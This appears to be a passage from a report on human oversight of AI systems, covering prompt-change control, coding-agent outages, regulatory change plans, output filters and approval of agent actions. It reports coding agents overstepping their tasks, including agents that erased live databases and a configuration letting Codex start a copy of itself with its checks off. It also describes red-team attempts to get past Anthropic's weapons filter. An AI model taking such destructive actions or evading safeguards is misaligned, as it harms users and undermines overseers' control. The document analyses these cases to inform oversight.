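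Rushing changes also carries risks. Forlini (2026) reported in *A failure of implementation* that IT teams in November 2026 were hurrying to fix security flaws that AI had uncovered, and some of the fixes caused system failures. People can also bypass the normal approval route by using the emergency one whenever they are in a hurry. The organization can at least count how often that happens.

### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

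In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said in a public post (reproduced by Neowin) that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. It said the change, which directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, violated its "internal policies and core values" (quoted by IT-Online). xAI did not name the person responsible.

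The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but it said the person who made this one bypassed it. More careful reviewers would not have helped, because the change never went through review. The weakness was that the live system accepted a prompt nobody had approved.

xAI announced three measures, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review. And it would have a team on call around the clock for bad answers that automatic systems had missed.

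Of these measures, only the added checks would prevent a repeat, and xAI gave no details of how they work. Someone who can bypass the review might also bypass publication, so the prompt on GitHub would no longer match the one in use. Publication still makes it easier for outsiders to notice official changes they object to. A monitoring team can shorten an incident, but only after users have seen the bad answers.

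xAI had already had a warning in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. Engadget and The Decoder (2025) both noted that xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change too. If both explanations are right, people bypassed xAI's control over prompts twice in about three months. Both explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in calling the changes unauthorised. Whoever ordered the edit, a few words in a prompt changed what a chatbot told the public, without any change of model.

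### Outages after changes made with coding agents

Coding agents write and install changes to software, including the configuration of other systems, and have made such changes far more frequent. *The Rollback Is the Product* (Paddo, 2026), a software blog post, cites Guillermo Rauch of the hosting company Vercel, who said in June 2026 that agents triggered more than half of Vercel's roughly six million deployments a day. Six months earlier, the share was under 3%. These figures include previews as well as live releases, so they are better evidence of who starts changes than of how often live websites change.

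Review has not kept up, judging by two sets of figures in the same post. The analytics company Faros AI examined data from 22,000 developers and found that changes merged without any review had risen by 31.3%. New Relic, a monitoring company, surveyed 200 engineering leaders, of whom 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human code at the time of review, but 78% reported more incidents in live systems that they traced to it. This may be because AI-generated code looks good to reviewers but fails in ways that reading it doesn't reveal, or because there is more of it. Neither dataset links reviewed changes to later failures, so paddo is right to leave the cause open.

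#### Kiro and the AWS disruption

The best-documented individual cases come from Amazon, which disputes much of the reporting on them. In December 2025, its cloud business, AWS, had a disruption in Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. Four employees attributed it to a change by Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, according to The Stack's summary of a Financial Times report. Amazon blames a misconfigured access role, and says the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers contacted the company about it.

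These accounts are closer than they seem. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. An agent can do harm this way, by using permissions that nobody meant it to have. Amazon is also right that an engineer with the same role could have made the same mistake by hand. In either case, the important mistake was in the permissions, and someone would have had to find it by reviewing the configuration before the agent started work.

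Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. The Stack said the company had not specified who counts as a peer. Having a colleague check whether an engineer needs access would address the cause Amazon gives, even if nobody senior looks at each change.

#### The disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one lasted six hours and kept customers from paying or seeing prices. The Financial Times obtained a briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with generative AI. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter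 for AI-generated code*.

Amazon says in a statement that reports of new approval requirements are false, and it told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off. It also says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. However, Roytburg describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, that include a senior vice president's plan to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon may have increased scrutiny without a formal sign-off rule. The case is therefore weak evidence that a major company adopted such a rule, and it provides no evidence that the rule works.

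Amazon's explanation of the one AI-related incident is more useful. An engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer who read only the resulting change might have approved it, since the error was in a document that the change didn't mention. Keeping the wiki up to date would have removed the cause. Amazon also concedes that its systems let the engineering team's error affect more than it should have, a problem that staged releases address.

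Changes made by people cause similar failures. On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's online office services went down worldwide for about a day, and the next day the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departing flights for more than four hours. Roda writes in *When nobody checks the work* that neither failure has been linked to AI and that both began with a routine change whose effects existing safeguards failed to detect or contain. Companies that apply stricter review only to AI-assisted changes would miss cases like these, so it is better to base extra review on the damage a change could do than on who or what wrote it.

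### When the model itself changes

A reviewer can read an edited prompt, but a new model version is a different set of perhaps hundreds of billions of numbers, and a list of the changed ones would be useless. For a model update, the reviewer has to rely almost entirely on tests and the supplier's description.

An average score can hide important changes. Suppose the shop's current model and the new version each get 190 of 200 test conversations right, but only two of their ten failures are the same. The new version then fails on eight conversations that the current model handled correctly, and these may include the test's only conversations about underage customers. The reviewer should look at those eight individually before approving the update.

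Many companies rent a supplier's model over the internet. If they request it by a general name, the supplier may be able to substitute a newer version without asking them. Requesting a fixed, dated version prevents this as long as the supplier offers it. When the supplier withdraws that version, companies must change models whether or not their reviewers are ready, so they need to start testing the replacement well before then.

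### Approving a range of changes in advance

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement works poorly for software that improves every time its maker retrains it. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed a way to review such changes in advance. Congress put the idea into law in December 2022, and according to an FDA webinar, the law applies to all types of device.

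The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device, and FDA reviews the two together. If FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer may later make the changes in the plan without asking again. FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of that version, notes that the guidance also covers labelling and quality-system duties.

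The plan has three parts in both versions. The details here are from the earlier text, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024):

- a description of each planned change, which should be specific and possible to test;
- a protocol for making it, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update reaches users;
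- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol deals with the risks.

FDA recommends that a predetermined change control plan contain only a limited number of changes, all of which must stay within the device's intended use. A manufacturer can plan to retrain a model on new data of the same type or to support another make of scanner, but not to make unspecified improvements later.

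#### An alarm for intensive care

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen from an intensive care monitor. The software sounds an alarm when a model detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms without missing many more real emergencies.

FDA leaves the figures open. Suppose the original model detects 90% of real episodes, a figure known as its sensitivity, and the plan allows a margin of 3 percentage points. The retrained model must then pass two tests. Its false-alarm rate must be significantly lower than the original's, and the data must show that its sensitivity is above

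90% − 3% = 87%.

The word "show" matters here. Suppose the new model detects 89.5% of the episodes in a test. If the test contained 400 episodes, the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 86.5% to 92.5%. Because the lower end is below 87%, the model fails. With 2,500 episodes and the same result, the interval runs from 88.3% to 90.7%, and the model passes. (This treats the original 90% as exact. A real comparison would also allow for uncertainty in that figure.)

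If the new model passes both tests, the manufacturer installs it, updates the label, tells users and documents the change. The manufacturer doesn't need to make a new submission to FDA.

Each updated version is always compared with the original device, which prevents a slow decline. If each version only had to come within 3 points of the one before it, five updates that each lost 2 points could all pass, and sensitivity would fall from 90% to 80%. When compared with the original, the second update would fail because its sensitivity would be 4 points lower.

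FDA also gives examples of changes that fall outside the authorised plan and need a new submission. In one variation, the retrained model turns out to be able to predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this improvement, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another example, involving software that recommends ventilator settings, the plan allows the change itself, but the manufacturer has to use a different standard for the correct answer from the one in its protocol. This needs a new submission because the authorised plan covers the method as well as the result.

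Although the guidance isn't binding, FDA considers that a device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" if its manufacturer departed from the plan. The manufacturer may not sell such a device across state lines, and FDA can seek to seize it or obtain a court order.

#### What the plan leaves to the manufacturer

FDA does not approve each update under the plan. If the manufacturer later makes another submission, it must summarise the earlier updates, but FDA does not intend to re-examine whether they were adequate. The manufacturer, which wants to release the update, therefore does most of the checking itself. US quality rules require it to review and approve design changes and keep records of them.

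An updated model can also meet the pass marks while performing worse in ways they don't measure. In the alarm example, suppose 5% of episodes involve patients with a rare heart condition, and the new model's sensitivity for them falls from 90% to 60%. If nothing else changes, overall sensitivity falls by 1.5 points, to 88.5%. In a test with 2,500 episodes, the lower end of the confidence interval would be about 87.2%, so the model would still pass. FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they will identify changes in performance for subgroups of patients, which would reveal the problem if the manufacturer had included patients with this condition as a subgroup.

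Plans can cover updates that software installs without a person's involvement, which FDA calls automatic. FDA will consider such plans but warns that they are more complex, and it suggests setting clear boundaries on the range of automatic updates. It also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. These criteria matter more when updates are automatic, because the tests in the plan may be the only safeguard that keeps bad new data from affecting patients.

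### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea but relies more on the provider's own judgement. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3, as adopted in 2024, defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

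A provider of recruitment software that corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt has not made a substantial modification. If it adds even a short instruction to rank people with career gaps lower, it probably has, because the change could introduce discrimination that the original assessment did not cover. If it adapts the software to decide which current employees to dismiss, it has also changed the software's purpose.

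Under the Act, when a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply. Article 15 requires providers to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will feed back into such a system as future inputs. In the recruitment example, software that learns from a company's hiring decisions could learn from decisions that its own rankings influenced.

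This resembles the FDA's plan, but approval may work quite differently. For most uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no regulator has to agree beforehand that the planned range of changes is reasonable. A provider could be tempted to describe future changes broadly so that few count as unforeseen. Authorities can challenge this later, but by then employers may have used the changed software on many applicants.

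Under Article 25, a company that uses a high-risk system can also become its provider, with the provider's duties, if it makes a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk. An employer that rewrites the prompt of a recruitment tool it bought should therefore ask whether the change would count as a substantial modification, even though it never trained a model.

The definition also helps determine when a system sold before the rules apply loses its exemption. The exemption ends when the system's design changes significantly, which the Act's preamble treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A small edit that changes a system's purpose could therefore end the exemption, while a routine update that the provider had planned and assessed might not.

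### Aircraft and models that keep learning

European aviation has taken a more cautious approach to learning in service. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance for machine learning applications. The guidance covers models that learn offline, before approval, and then stay fixed, but not online learning, in which a model adjusts its own weights while it operates.

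EASA gave the reason in its first AI roadmap, in 2020. Certification depends on showing that a particular piece of software is safe, and this becomes very difficult if the software changes afterward. An aircraft maker can still collect flight data and retrain a model on the ground, but the new version goes through the usual procedure for aircraft design changes before it flies. Leaving online learning out of the guidance left manufacturers without an agreed way to show that such a system was safe, though it didn't forbid online learning by law.

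Keeping a model fixed between updates sacrifices some performance. If a landing aid repeatedly misreads the markings on one new runway, a fixed model will keep misreading them until the maker releases an update. A model that learned in service might correct itself within days. It might also learn something false from a week of unusual weather, and different aircraft could end up with different models. An investigator would then have to reconstruct which version an aircraft was using at the time of an accident. For a function that could cause a crash, slower correction seems a reasonable trade-off.

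### Each change or a range of changes

The main advantage of having a person approve every change is that the reviewer can notice something no plan foresaw, such as the mismatch between the manager's reason and the new refund line. This depends on the reviewer having time to think. Individual review also suits rare, dangerous changes, like giving an agent a new permission.

Reviewing changes one at a time is a poor way to detect gradual decline. Suppose the assistant answers 95% of questions correctly, and each of ten edits to its prompt lowers that share by half a percentage point. Each edit could look harmless, but together they lower the share to 90%. The shop can catch this by comparing each new version with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version, as FDA's alarm example does. Reviewing each change also misses problems that begin without a change to the assistant, such as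 the old returns policy or a new group of customers whose questions it handles badly.

Approving a range of changes in advance lets experts agree on the tests before anyone is in a hurry to release. It also avoids delaying routine improvements, some of which make the system safer. But the plan depends on its tests, which can become outdated. An alarm that passed its tests on patients in 2024 may perform worse on patients in 2027. FDA therefore asks in its guidance how newer data will supplement or replace older data. Someone must still decide whether a particular change falls within the approved range, and that person usually works for the company that will benefit if it does.

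For the shop, a sensible range could cover changes to the assistant's tone that leave refunds, tools and permissions alone and pass the full set of test conversations against the original baseline. The manager's edit would fall outside this range because it changed who gets a refund. A range defined as "edits of fewer than ten words" would have included it. If the manager described the edit in good faith as a change of tone, the tests would have to catch it, so they need to include customers who ask for a refund they aren't entitled to.

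## Filtering outputs before they reach people

Even with a carefully reviewed configuration, an AI system will sometimes produce something harmful. An output filter automatically checks each output before anyone receives it, then releases it, blocks it or escalates it for a closer look. The output may be a text such as a news summary, a piece of advice or a decision to refuse someone a loan.

### How a filter sorts outputs

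Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines. A customer asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and the assistant drafts the reply "Yes, that's fine." This is bad advice for many blood pressure tablets. The filter, usually a second model trained on examples of harmful and harmless answers, reads the question and the draft and gives the draft a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the answer is more likely to be harmful.

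The company chooses thresholds for the score. It might release answers that score below 0.5, send those between 0.5 and 0.8 to a pharmacist, and block the rest. If the ibuprofen reply scores 0.6, the customer waits while a pharmacist reads it.

Lowering a threshold catches more harmful answers but also stops more harmless ones. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000,000 answers a month, of which 100 are harmful:

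| The filter flags scores above | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful share of all flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99 | about 20,000 (2%) | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 95 | about 5,000 (0.5%) | 1.9% |
| 0.8 | 70 | about 500 (0.05%) | 12% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless ones. Still, only 95 of the roughly 5,095 answers it flags are harmful, so a pharmacist would read about 54 flagged answers for each harmful one.

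The cause is the low base rate, the share of all answers that are harmful. Even a small percentage of 999,900 harmless answers produces many false alarms. A perfect catch rate would hardly help, since it would add only five real alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% while still catching 95 harmful answers would raise the harmful share of alarms to 16%. If 10,000 of the million answers were harmful, about two-thirds of the original filter's alarms would be correct. A supplier that tests its filter on a collection in which half the items are harmful will therefore see a much larger share of correct alarms than the pharmacists do.

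The company will also struggle to find out what its filter misses. At the middle threshold, the filter releases roughly 995,000 answers, five of which are harmful. Someone who read 10,000 of those answers at random would have about a 95% chance of finding none of the five.

### When to send an item to a person

A simple rule compares the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent. Send an item to a person when

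p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the item is harmful, d is the share of harmful items that the reviewer catches (her detection rate), L is the loss if a harmful item gets through, and c is the cost of one review.

Suppose a harmful answer causes an average loss of $10,000, a review costs $5, and the pharmacist catches half the harmful answers she sees. Review is worthwhile if p, the probability that an answer is harmful, exceeds 5 ÷ (0.5 × 10,000) = 0.1%. If she catches only 13.6% of them, the threshold rises to about 0.37%. A weaker reviewer should see fewer items because each review prevents less harm.

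The chance p must be for the individual item, not the average across everything the filter flags. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 adds about 15,000 alarms but only four harmful answers, so an answer in that range has about a 0.03% chance of being harmful. The pharmacist should not read those answers, even though the average chance across all flagged answers would still be well above 0.1%. Answers scoring between 0.5 and 0.8 have about a 0.55% chance of being harmful and are worth reading at either detection rate.

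A filter's score also may not be the probability that an answer is harmful. In this example, about one in 180 answers that score 0.6 is harmful, not six in ten. The company has to work out the real probability from answers that people have checked.

The rule leaves out wrongful rejections. A pharmacist who rejects a correct answer leaves a customer without advice she needed. Let M be the loss from withholding a harmless answer, and r the share of harmless answers that the pharmacist wrongly rejects. The expected cost of each choice is then:

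- release: p × L
- block: (1 − p) × M
- review: c + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × r × M

The company should pick whichever is cheapest. With M = $100 and r = 5%, the choices come out like this:

| Pharmacist catches | Release if p is | Review if p is | Block if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | below 0.11% | 0.11% to 8.2% | above 8.2% |
| 50% | below 0.20% | 0.20% to 1.8% | above 1.8% |
| 13.6% | below 0.73% | 0.73% to 1.0% | above 1.0% |

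As the pharmacist's detection rate falls, the range of risk in which her review is worthwhile almost disappears. Answers with a 0.55% chance of harm are worth her time if she catches half of the harmful ones, but not if she catches only 13.6%. At that lower rate, the company would do better to release these answers without review and spend the money on a better filter or on making errors easier for her to see.

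#### The reject option and learning to defer

The engineer C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970, for machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. Under Chow's "reject option", the machine makes no decision when its best guess is too uncertain. If a misread postcode costs $1 and having a clerk read the envelope costs 5 cents, the machine should hand over every envelope for which its best guess is less than 95% likely to be right. The rule gives each handover a fixed cost, so it in effect assumes that the clerk never makes a mistake.

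Later work on "learning to defer" drops that assumption. In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed that a model should learn when to hand over a case, taking into account the person who will receive it. Mozannar and Sontag introduced a training method with stronger mathematical guarantees in 2020. The model learns from past cases that include both the person's decision and the correct answer. If the pharmacist caught 90% of wrong doses but only 20% of dangerous combinations in those cases, the system can send her the doubtful doses and block the doubtful combinations.

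This should work better than a single value of d for every item. But it needs many cases with known correct answers, and what the model has learned about one pharmacist may be wrong for her replacement, or for the same pharmacist at the end of a long shift.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons questions

Some companies escalate doubtful items to a stronger program instead of a person. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter, which Anthropic built for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what is harmful, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples for the filter.

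The first of the filter's two stages is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers Claude computes internally while it writes. Claude produces those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can check every conversation. Anthropic trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) so that one odd word would not stop a harmless reply.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, made from a smaller Claude model, reads the conversation. The filter then combines the two results:

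final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These scores are logits, a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance of harm and negative numbers mean harm is less likely than not. If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or roughly a 44% chance of harm. The classifier can therefore outweigh a false alarm from the probe. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

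The classifier reads the user's question together with Claude's answer because some answers look harmless on their own. For example, "Yes, double it" could refer to a cake recipe or a drug dose.

Anthropic ran the filter on real Claude traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a "shadow deployment", in which a new system scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete filter would have refused 0.05% of queries. Per million queries, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. No team of people could read 55,000 conversations while the users waited. Escalating to a program also makes many false alarms acceptable, since most of them use only a little computing time.

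The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the false-positive rate on this traffic was at most about 0.05%, a tenth of the rate in the pharmacy example. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so a chemistry student might get far more refusals than the average customer.

To learn what the filter misses, Anthropic paid people to try to get past it. They had to obtain detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, and a method that worked for more than five counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The results for four designs show the trade-offs:

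| Design | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

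The final design adds by far the least computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the addition at about 1% of the computation needed to run the model. The final design refuses slightly more queries than the two designs before it. Its figure of 5.1 comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, so the differences in robustness among the three newer designs may be due to chance. Nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final design.

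Progress since the first version is clearer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in automated tests, that version cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Cunningham and colleagues report that it also refused 0.38% of live queries and added 23% to computing costs.

### Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages

A filter for weapons questions can use written rules that apply to everyone. But the safety of a medical message often depends on the patient, so clinics have an AI system draft the reply and a doctor check it before it goes out.

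A study by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, tested how well this works. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the set-up. The researchers gave 20 practising primary-care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 messages from fictional patients, each with an AI-generated draft reply. The doctors could edit each draft before they "sent" it. Four drafts contained serious errors:

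- a misspelt medicine name;
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, so d is about one third. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only five noticed the problem with the child's reply, and one corrected all four drafts. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use.

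If 1% of drafts had such errors, a clinic that sent 3,000 messages a month would start with 30 faulty drafts. Review would catch about ten of them, which would make it worthwhile under the rule above, but the other 20 or so would still reach patients.

The study was small and used only four errors. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the study can't show how often they would have made similar mistakes when writing replies themselves. The doctors also didn't know the patients. A doctor who has treated a child for years might remember a family history of diabetes and read the message differently.

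Other medical studies suggest that this kind of knowledge matters a great deal. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who dictated a note can check it against what she remembers saying. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

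Omissions are harder to notice because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. The same audit found six omissions. Most were probably minor, since doctors who wrote their notes by hand left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases, but the missing warning about the child's diabetes was not minor.

Reviewers often have to edit AI drafts as well as read them, so the cost c in the review rule has to include rewriting time too. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 2026 analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors, which compared AI-generated replies with real ones. The drafts often missed clinical context and in some cases could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient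 portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live trials, doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. The time savings were inconsistent, though many doctors felt that their workload had fallen.

### Laws that depend on human review

A company that applies the review rule chooses L itself and may count only its own losses. If a lender's software wrongly refuses a good applicant, the lender loses some interest, but the applicant may lose a house. The lender could therefore calculate that review isn't worthwhile. Several laws counter this by imposing a ban or a duty when no person has properly reviewed an output, so whether they apply depends largely on what counts as review.

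#### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. Under those two exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. That review happens after the decision, so it is not a form of prior approval.

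The word "solely" creates a loophole. If a bank's software refuses a loan and a clerk presses Confirm, the bank could argue that a person made the decision. The EU's data protection authorities rejected this kind of token involvement in guidelines from 2018. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data, so a clerk who sees only a score and a Confirm button would not qualify.

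The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A case can therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a person at the bank approves the decision.

The European Commission has proposed loosening the article. AK Europa objects that the proposal would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. An early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations between the EU institutions come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing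 article applies until they finish.

#### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulations contain a more exact definition. The state's privacy agency approved them on 24 July 2025, with an expected start date of 1 January 2026, as *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (Wagner, 2025) reports. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part that covers it.

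The rules apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in a significant decision, for instance about a loan, a home or a job. Technology substantially replaces a person if the business uses its output "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition of involvement, under which the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
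- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Suppose a landlord's software scores an applicant 40 out of 100, and an employee rejects everyone below 50. The employee may have the authority to make exceptions, but if she never opens the application, she fails the second condition. The landlord then has to inform applicants about the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out of it.

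All three conditions concern the reviewer's position and working method. A careful employee who looks at every file and agrees with the software every time could meet all three, even if the software is often wrong. The doctors in the 2025 study would probably have met them too, because they understood the drafts, could compare them with the patient's message and could change every word.

#### Editorial review under the AI Act

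Article 50 of the EU's AI Act allows human review as an alternative to labelling AI-generated text. Otherwise, anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI was involved. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, unlike the rules on high-risk systems, which were postponed. Fines under Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

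The publisher can omit the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) describe review as a "deliberate examination of the substance" by someone with relevant knowledge, which must at least include checking the facts. Under the guidelines, editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds.

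The European Commission also says that a spelling or grammar check, a cursory approval, an automated review, or an editorial policy that is not applied in practice does not count. In one of its examples, AI-generated articles need a label even though a second AI system reviews and edits them and a human editor then corrects the grammar. A storm warning needs no label if a public official approves it before it goes out and the agency takes responsibility for it.

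The exemption also ends if AI makes a substantive change after the review. If an editor approves an article and AI then rewrites its opening for the website, the publisher needs a new review or a label. The hash in an approval gate likewise ties the approval to the version a person saw.

These guidelines go further than the California definition because they require the reviewer to do a specific task, checking facts. An authority can ask for evidence of the checking, such as an editor's notes or corrections. However, the guidelines set no minimum for how many errors the editor must find.

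#### Medical messages in California

California's law on AI-written medical messages, AB 3030, has a much looser exception. A clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). The law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills (Morgan Lewis, *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI*, 2024).

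The exception makes sense if review catches the errors, because patients would soon ignore a disclaimer that appeared on every checked message. But a doctor can read a message attentively and still miss an error. If the doctors in the 2025 study had been writing to real patients in California, 15 of the 20 would have sent the reply about the child's "stomach bug" with its error intact, and the parents would not have received the disclaimer because a licensed doctor had read the message. Metnick, a health lawyer, warns that the exception could also give patients a false sense of security, and advises providers to make sure that review does not become a rubber stamp.

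## Approval of actions taken by AI agents

An output filter checks text before someone reads it. A coding agent also edits files, installs software and runs commands on its user's computer, so it can do damage before there is any text to check. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) cites an agent from the company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and one from Cursor that erased the live database of the firm PocketOS and its backup in 2026. Users rarely list what is off limits, so an agent has to infer the limits of its task and can complete it while also doing something nobody would have allowed.

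The makers of these agents first dealt with this by adding permission prompts, which ask the user to approve each risky command. The best-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because Anthropic has published data on both the prompts and the automatic check that has largely replaced them. Anthropic announced the check in March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. According to the announcement, Claude Code had until then asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command (a text instruction to the operating system).

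### How developers answer permission prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for its work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks many people approve commands by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't measure how well reviewers catch harmful actions. If only 1 command in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. Reviewers may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

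Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in Python or a similar language. The second kind of rule allows nearly as much as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off.

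*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let the company's coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python". One settings file allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks off.

Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code are almost as likely as others to approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. It was higher among those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those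 who did not (43%). The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact shares may not hold for developers in general.

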